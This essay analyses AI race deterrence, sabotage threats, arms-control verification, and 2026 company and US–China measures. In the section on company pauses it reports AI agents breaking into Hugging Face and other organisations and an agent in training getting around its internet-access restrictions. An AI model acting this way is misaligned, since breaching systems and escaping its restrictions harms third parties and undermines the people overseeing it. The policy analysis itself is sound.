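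A status quo can hold only if states can see what their rivals are doing. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), they often could not. Data centres and chips are fairly visible, but better algorithms are not. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because the company had needed much less equipment than its American rivals. A breakthrough might also come from any of a dozen or more laboratories, and faster than spies could report it. Spies who learn how advanced a rival's AI is may also learn how to copy it, so the rival has good reason to treat monitoring as theft.

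Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms. If a rival made a real bid for dominance in one year out of 20, and spies detected 80 per cent of real bids but also raised the alarm in 10 per cent of ordinary years, only about 30 per cent of alarms would be genuine. A government that valued stopping a real bid at 100 and put the drawbacks of sabotage at 20 on the same scale would attack at every alarm, and about seven in ten of its attacks would hit a project that was not a bid for dominance. If it put the drawbacks at 40, it would not attack on an alarm alone, so real bids would also go ahead. Cyberattacks with few drawbacks for the attacker therefore make the threat of sabotage more credible, but they also lead to more mistaken attacks.

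More rivals would make this worse, because the most frightened state decides when an attack happens. If four states watched the same project and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one false alarm that year would be 34 per cent.

### Red lines and limited retaliation

States also need a rough idea of what would provoke sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest a red line at "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research and development. Anthropic had not reached this in August 2026, when people still supervised the research that Claude led. But Claude's share of the work was growing quickly, and a foreign government would have to guess how close the company was to full autonomy.

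The critic David Abecassis argues that recursion could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years, and that states could use inspections to enforce earlier red lines. They also argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested exactly where that limit is. This comparison supports their argument only partly, because a cyberattack that caused a nationwide blackout would be obvious, whereas two governments could sincerely disagree about whether a research programme had become autonomous.

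The response also has to stay limited. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr criticised MAIM soon after it was published. Mazarr later restated their main objections. They argue that the threat isn't credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Each side would also watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, which could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

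The objection about hundreds of targets applies most strongly to a threat to destroy a rival's whole AI industry. Delaying one project might take only a few successful intrusions, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax. But a short delay may not deter a determined state, and a longer delay gives it more reason to retaliate.

Rehman and colleagues also argued that a state which halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is destroyed, so it may as well take the risk. Suppose success is worth 100 to a state, giving up advanced AI is worth 0, and a sabotaged attempt is worth −10. The state will try unless it thinks the chance of sabotage is above 91 per cent. If it could keep an ordinary AI industry worth 40 by staying within the limits, a chance of sabotage above 55 per cent would deter it. The threat works much better when a state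 has something to lose by exceeding the limits. This is a good reason for inspectors to distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that merely serve consumers, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM could be useful even against a state that races anyway. The state would have to spend money protecting its project, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This argument is in tension with the original advice not to fortify data centres. A threat of sabotage gives states a reason to fortify them, and rivals would then treat the fortifications as a sign of aggression.

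### Does sabotage preserve a status quo or presuppose one?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that MAIM will emerge by default because sabotage is easy and states will not wait for a rival to dominate them. Their own historical examples suggest otherwise. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States carried out neither attack, and the Soviet Union and China both built large arsenals. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that superintelligence would be a greater threat than a rival's first bombs, but leaders would have to believe this before the threat arrived.

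If states did threaten sabotage, MAIM could preserve a status quo, but this would largely depend on states already accepting their relative positions. An attack that delayed American companies by six months would remove most of China's seven-month lag, so China could gain from sabotage even if the Americans had crossed no line. American officials would therefore find it hard to tell whether an attack was meant to enforce a limit or to help China catch up. If both governments accepted the existing gap and agreed to rule out fully autonomous AI research, sabotage could enforce that agreement.

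Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence could also help to create a status quo. States will not rush to accept inspections without a strong reason, and fear of sabotage would provide one. The original paper likewise says the standoff should not last for decades. The Cold War offers some support, since the superpowers reached their understanding over Germany within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. But that is a single case, and the crisis could easily have ended in nuclear war.

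### Making an attack less attractive

Mueller's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues examines how a state could persuade its rivals not to attack its AI projects. The state could hide, harden or duplicate the most important parts of those projects. This is expensive, and the state has to pay for most of it in advance, while an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed. Protection also deters less when attacks cost almost nothing, because a rival may try a cyberattack even if it will probably fail.

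Another approach is to threaten retaliation. Mueller doubts that retaliation in kind would be enough, because a country losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI projects to destroy the leader's. The leader would therefore have to threaten something its rival valued more, and the rival might doubt that the leader would go that far over a minor attack. An attacker that expected to stay anonymous would be even harder to deter.

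Mueller's remaining approach, "reassure and reward", comes closest to a settled status quo because it makes peace more attractive. He cites Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. The United States could offer China joint projects or technology exchanges, or be more open about its aims. It could even deliberately leave its AI industry vulnerable, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, but Mueller thinks this would be difficult because the industry is so large and mostly privately owned.

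These approaches can conflict. A state cannot both fully protect its data centres and leave them vulnerable to reassure its rival, and technology it shares may help the rival attack. Mueller favours measures that avoid such trade-offs, such as better ways of identifying who carried out a cyberattack. He also advises the leading country not to oversell the military potential of AGI, although companies seeking investment have a strong incentive to do so.

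Mueller later developed the protective approach with David Frelinger in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), which recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter its adversaries' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is meant to enable the country to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, not to win the race or slow it down.

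Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives an economic argument for resilience. A country that copes well with accidents and misuse could gain more from AI in the long run than the country that took the early lead. If leaders believed this, they would see less advantage in moving first and have less reason to fear coming second.

Mazarr's "resilient equilibrium" would add formal pledges by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch China's progress closely, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and make its society more resistant to AI-related harm. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly through many small steps, so that no single moment offers either side complete dominance. Power would then shift slowly enough for the rivals to adjust, as in Fearon's example of a gradual rise. If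 he is wrong, the pledges will be hardest to maintain when one country is about to leap ahead.

Hiding missiles in submarines gives a rival less reason to attack, but hiding a data centre may protect the project that the rival fears. Debs and Monteiro's theory suggests that the rival might then attack on suspicion alone. Mazarr relies on better intelligence to reduce this danger, but each country would be trying to learn about its rival's projects while concealing its own.

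None of these strategies would make the race level off. Mazarr's plan includes continued investment, and Frelinger and Mueller explicitly avoid limiting the pace of progress. At best, the strategies would improve crisis stability and weaken the preventive motive while both countries kept building.

### How much would inspectors have to see?

Rivals could agree to limit the race, but each would need to know that the other was complying. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this need for verification is the main obstacle to most arms agreements, because inspections that reveal enough to catch cheating may also reveal enough to help the other side in a war.

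Suppose a limit on AI is worth 10 to each country, undetected cheating is worth 20, and cheating that inspectors catch is worth nothing. Inspectors who see only the outside of buildings catch 30 per cent of cheating and learn secrets worth 2. Cheating is then worth 14 on average, so both countries cheat. Inspectors who read the code catch 90 per cent, so cheating is worth only 2. But if they also learn secrets worth 12, neither country signs. An agreement needs an inspection method that catches more than half of all cheating and reveals secrets worth less than 10.

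Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that AI models fall into a "dead zone" where no method exists to check compliance without revealing too much else. Civilian and military versions look almost identical, and both are deeply embedded in the economy and the armed forces. Nuclear inspectors can visit a power station without learning much about a country's conventional forces. Inspectors of an AI model would probably need to see its algorithms, training data and uses, which could expose weaknesses in companies and armed forces.

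Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose that governments make military AI easier to recognise. Governments could require it to run on separate hardware or isolated networks, or to carry a technical marker that outsiders could check. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would enforce these standards, and companies would join to win government contracts and keep access to markets.

Their precedent is the separation of long-range missiles from space launchers. The two were deployed in similar ways in the 1960s, but by the 1970s the superpowers kept missiles in underground silos and launched satellites from above ground. This shows that policy can separate two uses of one technology, but the superpowers did it to protect their missiles, not to help inspectors. A government that gains from disguising military AI as civilian software has a reason to keep them alike.

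Computing power may be easier to monitor than models. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, and most of these chips go into large data centres that are hard to hide. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the chips to enriched uranium and want each chip to report its location. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips also occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors could later check the fingerprints against the training that a company had declared.

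Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that AI systems could examine code on site and report only whether a data centre was complying. They admit this is speculative. In the invented example, a method that caught 70 per cent of cheating and revealed secrets worth 3 would leave each country with 7, so both would sign.

Limits on chips would need frequent revision, however. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a limit that keeps both countries below a dangerous level today would have to be a ninth as high in two years. Companies can also train new models on the chips that serve their customers, so inspectors would have to know how each data centre used its chips as well as how many it had. And if an agreement froze present stocks, China would have to accept roughly one-sixteenth of America's computing power for training.

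### What the companies did in 2026

Companies restrained themselves several times in 2026, mostly for reasons that had little to do with their rivals. A company that pauses because its own model caused harm can resume once it fixes the problem, but restraint can settle a race only if it depends on what rivals do.

In February, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Similarly, the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model can reduce the danger by slowing down only while it is ahead. The leading American companies are nearly level, so Anthropic could rarely meet its condition for pausing.

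The pauses that summer followed break-ins by the companies' own models. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Path to Astra* (2026), published by OpenAI, reports that the company then paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's models had also broken into three organisations during tests, and in August the company reported pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks.

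OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. According to the Press Trust of India, the company paused all other training and use of its most capable models that involved outside tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. OpenAI was willing to give up some speed but did not ask its competitors to do the same.

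On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed something closer to a settlement in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with the general aim and promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI. The rivals made reciprocal commitments, but neither promised to slow down. The evaluators could still prepare the way for a slowdown by making it harder for either company to race in secret.

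Mark Zuckerberg implied a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported. He noted that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. If Meta sees less danger in racing than its competitors do, it has less reason to slow down with them, and they would lose more ground by slowing down without it.

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. According to the Associated Press, they agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It covers how each company supervises its own work, so a company could comply while developing AI as fast as it liked.

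### What the two governments agreed

*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) reports that American and Chinese officials discussed AI before Trump and Xi met in Washington in September. At that summit the two countries agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). They also agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026).

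Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the US and China would use the channel to alert each other to serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). The channel could improve crisis stability. If a company's AI agents escaped and attacked computers in the other country, a prompt warning might stop that country's government from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack.

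Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". It also cites a report by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, that Xi had called on both countries to keep AI under human control.

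This shared promise would limit how armed forces use AI, not how capable it becomes. It would be hard to verify, because a drone that waits for a human order can look identical to one that does not. Each government may keep the promise anyway, since neither wants its own weapons to start a war by accident.

The two countries remain much further apart on who should have the most advanced AI. On 16 November the United States tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, and China threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes the chip disputes as unresolved.

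Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi had said in July that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". Trump's position leaves little room for a common limit, and Xi's is hard to reconcile with a permanent American lead.

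Trump did hint at possible terms that week when he suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. China would have access to American chips but would always be at least a generation behind. Japan accepted a similarly inferior position in the Washington Treaty, but a later government rejected it.
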